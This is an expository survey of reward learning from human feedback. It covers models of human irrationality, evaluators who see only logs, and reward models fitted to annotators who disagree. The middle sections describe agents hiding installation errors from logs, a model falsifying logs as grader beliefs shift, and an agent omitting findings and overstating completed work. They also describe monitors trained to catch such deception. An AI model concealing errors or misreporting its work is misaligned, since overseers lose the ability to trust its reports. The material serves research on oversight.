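Replacing a fixed, wrong model of people with one learned alongside the reward doesn't solve the problem if behaviour is the only evidence. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 impossibility result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, which shows that many pairs of a reward and a way of acting on it fit any behaviour perfectly. Bob, the smoker in Steinhardt and Evans's essay, might value his health and fail to act on it. He might also be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what he does. Or he might want the opposite of everything he seems to want and always choose the actions that achieve it least.

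More data does not help to choose between these pairs of a reward and a way of acting on it. Reversing both leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged in every environment, so choosing new environments, as Villin and colleagues do, does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest pair does not rule out the degenerate ones. A realistic account of human biases is much longer than the description "perfectly rational".

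People infer each other's goals all the time, but they bring assumptions with them, for instance that hardly anyone wants to be in pain. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out learning such assumptions from behaviour but not supplying them.

The assumption can be quite weak. Assuming that people take the best action more often than any other rules out the perverse explanation. By the 2023 result, it is also enough for a Boltzmann learner to find the optimal policy in the environment it has observed. But this assumption is false for the people whose irrationality matters most, such as the smoker.

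A different response is to study people's mistakes where their goal is known. A learner could model how someone plans by watching them play chess to win, then use that model in other tasks. This replaces the missing information with the assumption that people make the same kinds of mistake in different tasks. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps, using demonstrations across similar tasks. They ran into considerable practical difficulties and concluded that the approach is hard without prior knowledge of the bias.

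### Choosing a human model

Designers can also write known biases into the model by hand. Temptation is a good candidate, because no fixed discount rate explains it. Suppose eating cake is worth 6 today and skipping it brings a health benefit worth 10 tomorrow. Someone who divides the value of anything $t$ days away by $1 + t$ prefers the cake, since 10/2 is only 5. Ten days in advance, the same person plans to skip the cake, because 10/12 is more than 6/11. With a fixed discount rate $\gamma$, eating the cake requires $10\gamma < 6$, but planning to skip it requires $10\gamma > 6$.

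A 2016 paper by Owain Evans and colleagues used an approximation of hyperbolic discounting to model people in inverse reinforcement learning, and others have modelled attitudes to risk in the same way. In a 2021 empirical study, Lawrence Chan and colleagues confirmed that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that more accurate models reduce them. They also found that a learner that knows the type of irrationality can infer a reward better from an irrational person than from an optimal one.

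Richer models still have parameters that someone has to get right. Skalse and Abate leave open whether hyperbolic discounting is as sensitive to its parameters as ordinary discounting. Learning a model avoids the need to choose these parameters by hand, but its assumptions about values have to come from somewhere other than behaviour.

The remaining approach is to accept that the model will be wrong and choose one whose errors do little harm. The evidence here favours assuming Boltzmann rationality over optimality, and including too many possible choices over leaving some out. It also favours inferring the noise level instead of fixing it in advance, as the robot arm did when it inferred how far to trust a push. These choices have little downside, but none of them corrects a wrong discount rate or a confusion of means with ends. The designer needs other evidence to correct those errors, some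 of which is easy to get. For example, a robot can ask the shopper whether she saw the other pack, or ask Alice whether she likes vegetables.

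## Evaluators who see only part of what the system did

Asking people what they want helps only if they know what they are judging. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was learning to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched it on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they mistakenly believed it had grasped it. The same kind of mistake can happen when a language model runs commands or searches the web and the user sees only the result. In the cases below, the system sees more than the person judging it, which is a different problem from an imitator seeing less than its demonstrator.

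### Training on what the evaluator believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns from such an evaluator. The system produces a trajectory $\tau$ with a true total reward $G(\tau)$, but the evaluator sees only an observation $O(\tau)$, such as a log. She forms a belief $B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))$ about which trajectory lies behind the log, and values the log at the average reward under that belief:

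$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B\big(\tau' \mid O(\tau)\big)\, G(\tau')$$

When she compares two logs, her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with these believed totals in place of the true ones. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything. If each trajectory always produces the same log, then with unlimited comparisons RLHF infers $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$, up to a constant. Training therefore selects the policy with the highest believed return $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, which may not have the highest true return $J(\pi)$. DPO has the same flaw because it fits the same comparisons.

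The two returns would be equal if the evaluator knew exactly which policy produced the log and reasoned perfectly about it. That is unrealistic, partly because training keeps changing the policy.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error of a trajectory is the amount by which the evaluator's valuation exceeds the true total, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the shortfall in the other direction. Averaging over the trajectories a policy produces gives $E^+(\pi)$ and $E^-(\pi)$. Lang and colleagues use them to define two failures, neither of which refers to intentions:

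- A policy shows **deceptive inflation** relative to a reference policy if it has a higher $E^+$ and a higher believed return.
- It shows **overjustification** if it has a lower $E^-$ and a lower true return. It gives the evaluator a more accurate picture, but at a cost that outweighs the benefit.

Their main theorem compares a truly optimal policy $\pi^*$ with a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ that maximises believed return, where neither is optimal by the other's standard. In this case, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show at least one of the two failures relative to $\pi^*$. The proof uses the identity $J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$, which holds for every policy. Since $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher believed return than $\pi^*$ and a lower true one, it must also have a larger $E^+ - E^-$. It therefore has a higher $E^+$, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower $E^-$, which is overjustification.

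If the evaluator misjudges every policy's return by at most $\varepsilon$, training loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of return, the same bound as for a nearly complete list of features. But training favours the policies she overrates, so her accuracy on the behaviour seen so far is weak evidence about the size of $\varepsilon$.

### An installer that hides its errors

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. It can run the second installation normally or redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. The total reward is 1 for installing only the drivers and 11 for also installing CUDA successfully. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4 when the log shows the error and −5 when the agent hid it.

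Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. If the log shows only the driver installation, the evaluator thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there or to have hidden a failed CUDA installation. She therefore values this log at (1 − 5)/2 = −2.

| Policy | True return | Believed return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
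| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, because a silent log looks better to the evaluator than a logged failure. This policy has an overestimation error of 1.5, compared with zero for the honest installation, so it is an example of deceptive inflation. RLHF stops selecting it once the evaluator gives a hidden failure a probability above 5/6, because she then values the silent log below −4. In simulations, the learned behaviour switched at exactly this threshold.

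An evaluator's suspicion can also lower the agent's true return. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, for a return of 1. But if the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, it values stopping at −4.4. The agent instead attempts the installation with full logging to show that it is hiding nothing, which is called overjustification. The true expected return of this attempt is −2.5, which is 3.5 less than the return from stopping.

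In the first case, hiding errors caused an expected loss of only 0.5, because a hidden failure was only one unit worse than a logged one. A trusting evaluator can reward much more harmful concealment. If she gives a hidden failure a probability of 1%, she still rewards hiding errors even when it makes each failure 400 units worse, which is an expected loss of 200.

### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

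If a learner is given the evaluator's beliefs about each log, it can look for rewards that explain her choices under those beliefs. In a second example, an agent has installed Python and may go on to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Compared with stopping, trying to install NumPy adds 5 to the reward if it succeeds and subtracts 1 if it fails. By default, a successful installation leaves no message. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means success values a silent log at 4.5 above stopping, so standard RLHF teaches the agent to stop and let her assume that NumPy is installed. A learner that is given the 90% figure can divide 4.5 by 0.9 and recover the correct value of 5, because other logs reveal what stopping is worth.

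The CUDA example has no such solution. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, and is worth 11 either way. If the evaluator considers the two equally likely, her feedback also fits values of −9 for the normal installation and 31 for the one that suppresses errors. A learner that settles on those values will hide errors even though its model of her beliefs is perfect. In general, Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback cannot rule out adding any function $G'$ that some reward function can produce and that averages to zero under her belief for every log:

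$$\sum_{\tau} B(\tau \mid o)\, G'(\tau) = 0 \quad \text{for every } o$$

In experiments by Lang and colleagues, a learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs found the true optimum in three of four cases, and standard RLHF found it in none. In the fourth, the CUDA case in the table, both learners hid errors. One of the three successes also involved ambiguity, and they attribute that success to luck. They also construct a case in which some rewards that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than maximising believed return.

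When there is no such ambiguity, a slightly wrong belief model does limited damage. If the learner in the NumPy example assumes 80% instead of 90%, it infers a value of 5.6 instead of 5. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if the error in the beliefs is small enough, the error in the inferred returns is at most proportional to it. But the multiplier can be large. If an evaluator gives silent success a 2% chance, and so values the silent log at 0.1, a learner that assumes 1% will infer a value of 10 instead of 5.

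Lang and Forré describe an evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the ball was grasped, because nobody forms a probability for every sequence of states a computer might go through. If the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, a learner with access to that belief can attribute her approval to grasping. Lang and Forré also relax the requirement that the belief model be exact. Instead, the model only has to be able to represent every combination of values and feedback compatible with the evaluator's true beliefs, and the available observations must leave no ambiguity within it. As with a robot's list of features, a richer model meets the first condition more easily but needs more feedback to meet the second. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested the idea.

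### Asking the system what it knows

The system usually has better information than its evaluators about what happened, so one could train it to answer their questions. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the difficulty of getting honest answers this way the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove two limits on what feedback can achieve here in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They call an answer honest if the system assigns it the highest probability. An evaluation simulator is a system that gives whichever answer the evaluator would judge to be true.

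Suppose a system is trained to say whether code works, and gets a reward of 1 whenever it agrees with a human reviewer. The reviewer tends to overlook one kind of bug. When the code has such a bug, the system assigns a 95% probability to the code being broken and an 80% probability to the reviewer saying it works. Answering "works" gives an average reward of 0.8 and answering "broken" gives 0.2, so the best policy repeats the reviewer's mistake. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, given what the system can observe, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Their first theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that is optimal under the training reward is an evaluation simulator.

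Random mistakes do not have this effect. If the reviewer instead got 20% of all verdicts wrong at random, "broken" would still match her verdict 77% of the time.

The second theorem covers an evaluator that is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. An honest system and an evaluation simulator then earn the same reward throughout training, so a training method that does not favour one over the other may produce either. The reward in this case is ambiguous, whereas in the first theorem it is misspecified because it penalises some honest answers.

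### How far the assumptions hold

Both theorems concern systems that are optimal under the training reward, but real systems fall short of that, which can help. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues found that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoid some of the weaker model's errors, perhaps because the correct rule was easier to learn than the errors. But further training may erode this advantage. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late checkpoint from reinforcement learning in OpenAI's o3 line of models. The researchers gave versions of each checkpoint opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards honesty or completing the task. These beliefs hardly affected the early checkpoint's willingness to falsify a log or break an explicit promise, but they affected the late checkpoint's much more. The comparison covers two tasks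 and one line of models, but the change is in the direction the first theorem suggests.

The proof of the first theorem also assumes that an answer affects nothing except the reward. That assumption fits a system that labels code, but an agent that reports on its own work can also change what the evaluator will find. Lang and colleagues' theorem allows for actions, but assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment and not on what the agent says about it. Real agents usually write their own reports. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, includes a coding case in which the agent correctly diagnosed a defect and noticed that the visible tests could not expose it. The agent left the file unchanged, omitted these findings from its report, and overstated how complete the work was. However, the benchmark is designed to put agents under pressure to report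 success, so it doesn't show that flawed feedback caused the behaviour.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. This makes honesty easier to define, so dropping the assumption would probably make the problem harder. It is more useful to question the restriction to feedback on behaviour. Developers could also use evidence about a system's internal workings, and the theorems leave open whether this would favour honesty. The second theorem also does not establish how often a given training method would produce an evaluation simulator.

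### Giving the evaluator more to see

A monitor that reads every command would notice that the installer had redirected its error messages. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train such a monitor together with the agent. The monitor reads the whole trajectory and either describes a deception or reports that it found none. A separate language model, the verifier, checks this claim. It gives $c$ points for a correct accusation, 0 for a correct report of no deception, and $-c$ for anything else. The monitor maximises this score $V$, and the agent maximises its ordinary reward minus $\lambda V$.

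The penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains by deceiving. With the returns in the table, hiding errors looks better by 1 and leads to a hidden failure half the time, so any penalty above 2 per exposed failure is enough. Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the monitor learns to expose deception correctly and the agent does not deceive. The result still holds if verifier errors are smaller than $c/2$ and the penalty remains large enough. A correct claim scores at least $c$ more than an incorrect one, so errors this small cannot reverse their order.

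In tests on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method beat the strongest alternative by 26.0% at reducing deception in a role-playing task. It raised the rate of success without deception by 15.3% in a search task and 39.8% in a shopping task. The gains persisted when a noticeably weaker model monitored a stronger one.

The limit of $c/2$ applies to the worst case over all trajectories and claims. If the verifier consistently misses one kind of deception, the guarantee no longer holds, and the agent can learn to exploit that failure just as it could exploit the human evaluator's. In the formal version, the agent earns a bonus of $\lambda c$ when it deceives and the monitor reports that nothing is wrong. Seeing more also doesn't help a reviewer who would miss a bug even with the code in front of her.

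### Checking where feedback is unreliable

Since full inspection is expensive, it makes sense to save it for cases where ordinary feedback is untrustworthy. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to show how much this helps. In his model, feedback is biased in a share $\alpha$ of situations, and the learner has to find out which of two possible worlds it is in. The worlds differ only in those situations. There, a label favours the truly better action with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ in one world and $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ in the other. Labels elsewhere are coin tosses. If $\gamma$ is the loss from acting as if in the wrong world, he argues that a learner with an oracle that flags the biased situations can bring its loss below $\eta$ with about

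$$\frac{1}{2\alpha\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{\gamma}{\eta}$$

queries. For $\alpha = 1\%$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a tenfold reduction in loss, this comes to about 11,500. Gaikwad counts every situation the learner draws as a query, but it needs labels only for the 115 or so that the oracle flags. His lower bound for a learner without the oracle is about 1,100 queries in the same case. Both figures grow as $1/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$, so the two theorems do not show that the oracle reduces the number of situations the learner must go through. What it saves is labels.

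A more serious problem arises when action A is better in the first world and action B in the second, as in the synthetic environment that Gaikwad proposes. In the first world, labels favour A with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$. In the second, they favour B with probability $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$, and so favour A with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ again. Because the labels have the same distribution in both worlds, the learner cannot work out which world it is in from any number of them, with or without the oracle. Gaikwad's proof treats each label as showing whether the evaluator chose the truly better action, but a learner could see this only if it already knew which action was better. The paper describes experiments but has placeholders instead of results.

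The idea still works if the flagged cases get labels from a more reliable source. If a careful reviewer is right 90% of the time in both worlds, about eight labels achieve the same tenfold reduction. Real blind spots rarely involve just one yes-or-no question, so they would take more labels. Someone also has to find the blind spots. Gaikwad suggests flagging cases where two preference models disagree, but if both learned from evaluators with the same blind spot, they will agree. Comparing ordinary labels with trusted ones on a random sample avoids this problem.

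In the CUDA example, the unreliable cases are the silent logs, so they are easy to identify. If the evaluator inspects a share $q$ of them in full and scores each failure she finds at its true −5, a hidden failure scores $-2 - 3q$ on average. Honest logging then scores higher only if she inspects more than two thirds of the silent logs. If she also subtracts 17 for every concealment she discovers, inspecting just over one in ten is enough. A large penalty can therefore deter hiding even when checks are rare, but it also increases the harm done by a false accusation.

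### Telling the model who is judging

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, propose keeping the imperfect feedback but describing the evaluator in every training prompt. When the model is deployed, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any used in training. They hope the model will learn to fit its answers to the evaluator described, and so leave out the errors that came from the weaker evaluators.

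The first experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on political texts written from four viewpoints, two progressive and two conservative. One version was trained with the correct viewpoint label on each text, one with shuffled labels and one with no labels. All three were tested on 1,350 new pairs of prompts. The correctly labelled version was given the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training, and an automated grader rated 64.8% of its answer pairs as even-handed, compared with 49.4% for shuffled labels and 49.8% for no labels. The original model, which had none of the biased training, scored 82.0%, although it also refused more often. The correct labels therefore undid about half of the damage from the biased data.

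The second experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. When the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying "incorrect" and $s$ for agreeing, with $s$ varying between 0.5 and 1.5. A label in the prompt gave $s$ as a "suggestibility level" from 33% to 100%. At a level of 0%, which it had not seen in training, the model approved 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% when trained without labels. It learned to use the label in six of the nine training runs and remained as sycophantic as before in the other three.

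This test is easier than the real problem. Whenever $s$ was below 1, the honest answer earned more reward, so about half of the training examples already rewarded honesty, and the model could tell which ones from the label. Without labels, agreeing with a wrong answer and rejecting it earned the same on average. The right behaviour was also easy to reach in the first experiment, because an unbiased text lies between the progressive and conservative ones. If every available reviewer overlooks a bug, no label in training would come with a reward for reporting it.

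Harris and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that the descriptions may be inaccurate. They reply that describing how one gives feedback is easier than giving perfect feedback. The second is that the model may treat the ideal evaluator as fictional and keep answering for the real one. They expect the description to influence the model's answers to some extent, because labels were informative throughout training, but they say they are uncertain. Friedl and colleagues' second theorem gives a reason for that uncertainty, since a model can earn the same reward on every training example whether it answers as the described evaluator would judge or as the developers would judge after reading the description.

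## One reward model fitted to annotators who disagree

Developers can describe the evaluator in a training prompt only if the dataset records who gave each label and by what standard, and preference datasets often don't. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is absent from the training data. This includes the annotator's identity and instructions, and even the day of the week. A standard reward model gives each response a single score across all these contexts, even if the responses should be ranked differently in each.

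### Helpful or harmless, without a record of which

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model could infer the criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the second half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion, which made the criterion harder to infer.

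They then fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B to predict the labels. For the test, they collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair contained a safe response and a harmful one, and the jailbreak rate was the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful one higher.

A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels had a jailbreak rate of 52.4%, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness labels. But in ordinary conversations, the harmlessness model picked the more helpful response 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. The model trained on both kinds of label had a jailbreak rate of 25.1% and picked the more helpful response 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model. These figures describe small reward models from 2023, and the study did not include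 training a chatbot against them. The theorem used to explain the result applies to models of any size.

### Why the reward follows Borda count

Borda count is a voting rule that scores an option by how often it beats a randomly drawn alternative. Take one prompt with $n$ possible responses, and let $P(a \succ c)$ be the share of judgements that favour $a$ over $c$, with $P(a \succ a) = \tfrac12$. The Borda count of $a$ is

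$$B(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c P(a \succ c)$$

Suppose the learner has unlimited comparisons, sees every pair equally often and can give each response any score. The Bradley-Terry fit minimises $-\sum_{a,c} P(a \succ c)\log\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)$. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $r(a)$ is zero, which gives

$$\sum_c \sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) = \sum_c P(a \succ c) = n\,B(a)$$

The left side is $f(r(a))$, where $f(t) = \sum_c \sigma(t - r(c))$ is the same increasing function for every response. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. If some response always wins, raising its reward always improves the fit, so no finite reward is best. Adding a small penalty on large rewards restores a best fit, and the ranking still follows Borda count.

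*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the key equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy trained with DPO also follows Borda count when annotators disagree.

### A minority that cares a great deal

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, matters greatly to a few users and mildly annoys the rest. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes, and everyone picks whichever of two responses is worth more to them:

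| Response | Value to low-income users | Value to other users | Average value | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | −0.97 |
| Essay tips | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Campus visits | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.97 |

The fitted reward ranks grants last, although they have the highest average value. If grants were worth 1,000 to low-income users instead of 10, every comparison would have the same result, so the fitted reward would not change.

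No algorithm could recover the averages from these data. Suppose everyone values response A at 0, while half the population values B at 3 and the other half values it at −1, for an average of 1. In a second population, half value B at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Comparisons split evenly in both populations, so any method that uses only comparisons must return the same answer for both and be wrong about one. Real choices are noisier, and people make fewer mistakes when they care more, so their choices reveal something about how much they care. But according to Halpern and colleagues, the overall shares still do not determine the averages unless the chance of choosing a response rises linearly with its advantage.

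Borda count ranks responses by average value if opinions vary around the average in the same way for every response. Ignoring how strongly people feel can also be an advantage, since a small group with extreme preferences might otherwise outweigh everyone else.

Borda count can also disagree with majority rule. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. B is valued at 3 by 90% of people and at 1 by the rest, and everyone values C at 2. A has the highest average value, and 60% of people prefer it to B and to C. But 90% prefer B to C, which gives B a Borda count of 0.60 against 0.57 for A, so the fitted reward ranks B first. The Bradley-Terry model is misspecified here. Under that model, if 60% prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, then 93% must prefer A to C. Only 60% do, so no scores can match all three shares.

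Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If a fifth of the population, all of whom rank A above B and B above C, falsely mark C as better than B, B's count drops to 0.53 and A wins.

### Paraphrases and majority votes

When no reward fits the annotators' preferences exactly, the fitted reward depends on which pairs they compared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley-Terry fit minimises the average KL divergence between the true and predicted split of preferences on each pair, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Similarly, the straight line fitted to a curve depended on where the observations were.

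Near-duplicate responses change these weights. Suppose the data in the last example also include two paraphrases of B, and people have no overall preference among the three versions. A now gets a Borda count of 0.58, because it faces more opponents that it beats 60% of the time, while each version of B gets 0.56. B loses first place to A, although nobody's preferences have changed. Language models produce paraphrases easily, so the number of copies of an answer may depend more on how developers sampled the responses than on what people want.

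Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang. The remedy weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses closer to it than to any other candidate. If the three versions of B together get the weight that B had alone, B returns to first place. The method depends on a measure of distance between texts, so someone has to decide when two answers count as the same.

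Many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Every share then becomes 0 or 1, and Borda count reduces to the number of majority votes a response wins, known as the Copeland rule. In the example with A, B and C, this ranks A first, as average value does. But it does not help the low-income students, because campus visits still win every vote.

Majority labels also don't distinguish a 51% majority from a 99% one. If the labels are consistent with a single ranking, scaling up rewards that follow that ranking always improves the fit, so the gaps between rewards depend on when training stops or how strongly it penalises large rewards. The gaps then no longer show how divided the annotators were, even though they help determine how far training moves the policy from the reference policy. If the majority preferences form a cycle, no ranking can match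 them all.

### Unanimous preferences that a linear reward reverses

If the reward model can give each response a free score, it ranks $a$ above $b$ whenever everyone prefers $a$, because $a$ then has the higher Borda count. Real reward models cannot score responses independently, because they have to generalise to new ones. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, it can fail to rank $a$ above $b$ even if everyone prefers $a$.

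A smaller version of their construction has four responses with two features each. A group of 80% weights the features (1, 4) and the other 20% weights them (−1, 0):

| Response | Features | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 1.81 |
| B | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 1.05 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−0.01, 0.005) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.006 |

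Everyone prefers D to C, the larger group because of D's second feature and the smaller group because D has less of the first. But the Bradley-Terry fit, with weights of about (0.76, 0.29), ranks C above D. The comparisons show that 80% of people prefer A to B and B to C, but not that the larger group sees a much bigger gap between B and C, so the fit gives the second feature too little weight. D and C are also so similar that ranking them correctly would barely improve the fit. A linear reward can rank D above C. For example, averaging the two groups' weights gives (0.6, 3.2), which does so.

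The theorem covers a broad family of convex loss functions. The published proof contains a wrong weight vector, but Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the error can be corrected. Ge and colleagues also prove that majority labels do not solve the problem. Any method that uses only majority verdicts and returns a linear ranking will sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. A more flexible reward is not enough either. Nasipuri and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extend the failure to polynomial rewards of bounded degree. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that unanimity holds if the compared pairs cover all directions in the feature space evenly.

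In the four-response example, the reversed gap is only 0.006, so a policy trained on this reward would hardly favour C. To see how often reversals happen in practice, Nasipuri and colleagues used data in which five people ranked four AI-written statements on each of 500 questions. A linear Bradley-Terry fit reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences. Their own method reversed 0.44% and 1.72%, respectively. Both methods were tested on the same comparisons they were fitted to, so these rates do not show which would do better on new responses. Developers usually train the features along with the weights, and the linear theorem does not cover that case.

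Ge and colleagues propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it goes through the remaining responses in order of how many majority contests they win and takes the first one that some linear reward can put there without reversing a unanimous preference. This works if every annotator's ranking is linear in the features. If no linear reward respects all the unanimous preferences, the rule returns nothing. Nasipuri and colleagues avoid this by adding a separate correction to each response's linear score and keeping the total correction as small as possible. The total measures how far the required ranking lies outside the model class. A new response has no correction, so it gets only the linear score.

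### Telling types of annotator apart

If one reward cannot represent everyone, a learner could try to identify the different kinds of annotator, but a single comparison per person is not enough to do this. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A. Annotators in both populations split evenly on every pair, yet the natural compromise is B in the first and C in the second.

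Asking people to pick the best of all three distinguishes the populations, because nobody in the first picks B and nobody in the second picks C. Asking each person for two comparisons also works. In the first population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in the second, everyone who prefers A to B prefers C to B. Both methods show which preferences occur together in one person, information that is lost when single comparisons are pooled.

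The result for language models comes from *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity: The Necessity of Ternary Preferences* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025). According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), the result is that pairwise preferences cannot identify annotator types and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Halpern and colleagues describe a weaker requirement, in which two comparisons per annotator are enough under mild conditions if rewards are linear in known features.

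Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways, so describing how common each ranking is among annotators takes 23 independent numbers. Asking annotators to pick the best of three responses supplies at most eight, and asking them to compare pairs supplies at most another six. The remaining information has to come from assumptions, such as that there are only a few types of annotator.

Even with few types of annotator, an even split in the labels can mean that people disagree or that they do not care. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in the data reflects lasting differences between people, ties hidden by a forced choice, or both. Letting annotators mark a tie would help separate these cases, although some labels express no preference at all.

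### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, does not try to identify types. It gives each response a probability distribution over scores, and the chance that $a$ beats $b$ is the chance that a random draw from $a$'s distribution is higher than one from $b$'s. One version uses a normal distribution for each response, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

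$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The other version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. The model can infer the spread from single comparisons because a controversial response has a distinctive pattern of wins and losses. In the earlier example, a wide distribution for A explains why A beats both B and C 60% of the time, even though B is much more popular than C. The spread represents disagreement rather than a shortage of data, so more data does not make it disappear.

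The method detected the mixture of criteria in HH-RLHF. With normal distributions, the text of the prompt and response explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness labels alone, 77% when it was trained on harmlessness labels alone, and 53% when it was trained on both.

The researchers then used the spread to make the reward more cautious. They scored each response by the bottom 1% point of its distribution instead of the mean, which penalises responses that do very badly by one of the criteria. All the models in this table were trained on the combined labels:

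| Score used | Jailbreak rate | Picks the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution did not help by itself, since both versions had higher jailbreak rates than the standard reward when scored by the mean. The improvement came from cautious scoring. With ten scores, the number of harmful responses preferred dropped from 47 to 25 out of 187, while helpfulness fell by two percentage points. With the normal distribution, the number dropped only to 38, which is weak evidence of an effect.

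Scoring by the bottom of the distribution works well when disagreement signals danger, but poorly when a minority needs something that others don't. In the admissions example, grants and campus visits are each worth nothing to one of the groups, so a cautious score would favour essay tips, which have the lowest average value. The method needs no information about annotators, but it cannot distinguish these two kinds of disagreement. When developers know which criterion produced each label, they can train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and decide explicitly how to combine them. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend their method for cases where the criterion is unknown, for instance because annotators interpreted the same instructions differently.

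### Several rewards, or one for each user

A mixture model assumes that annotators fall into a small number of types. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes versions of DPO that use expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between estimating each annotator's type and fitting a policy to each type. These methods need rankings or several labels from each person to find the types reliably. The designer must also choose the number of types, and the model assigns anyone who fits none of them to types that misrepresent them.

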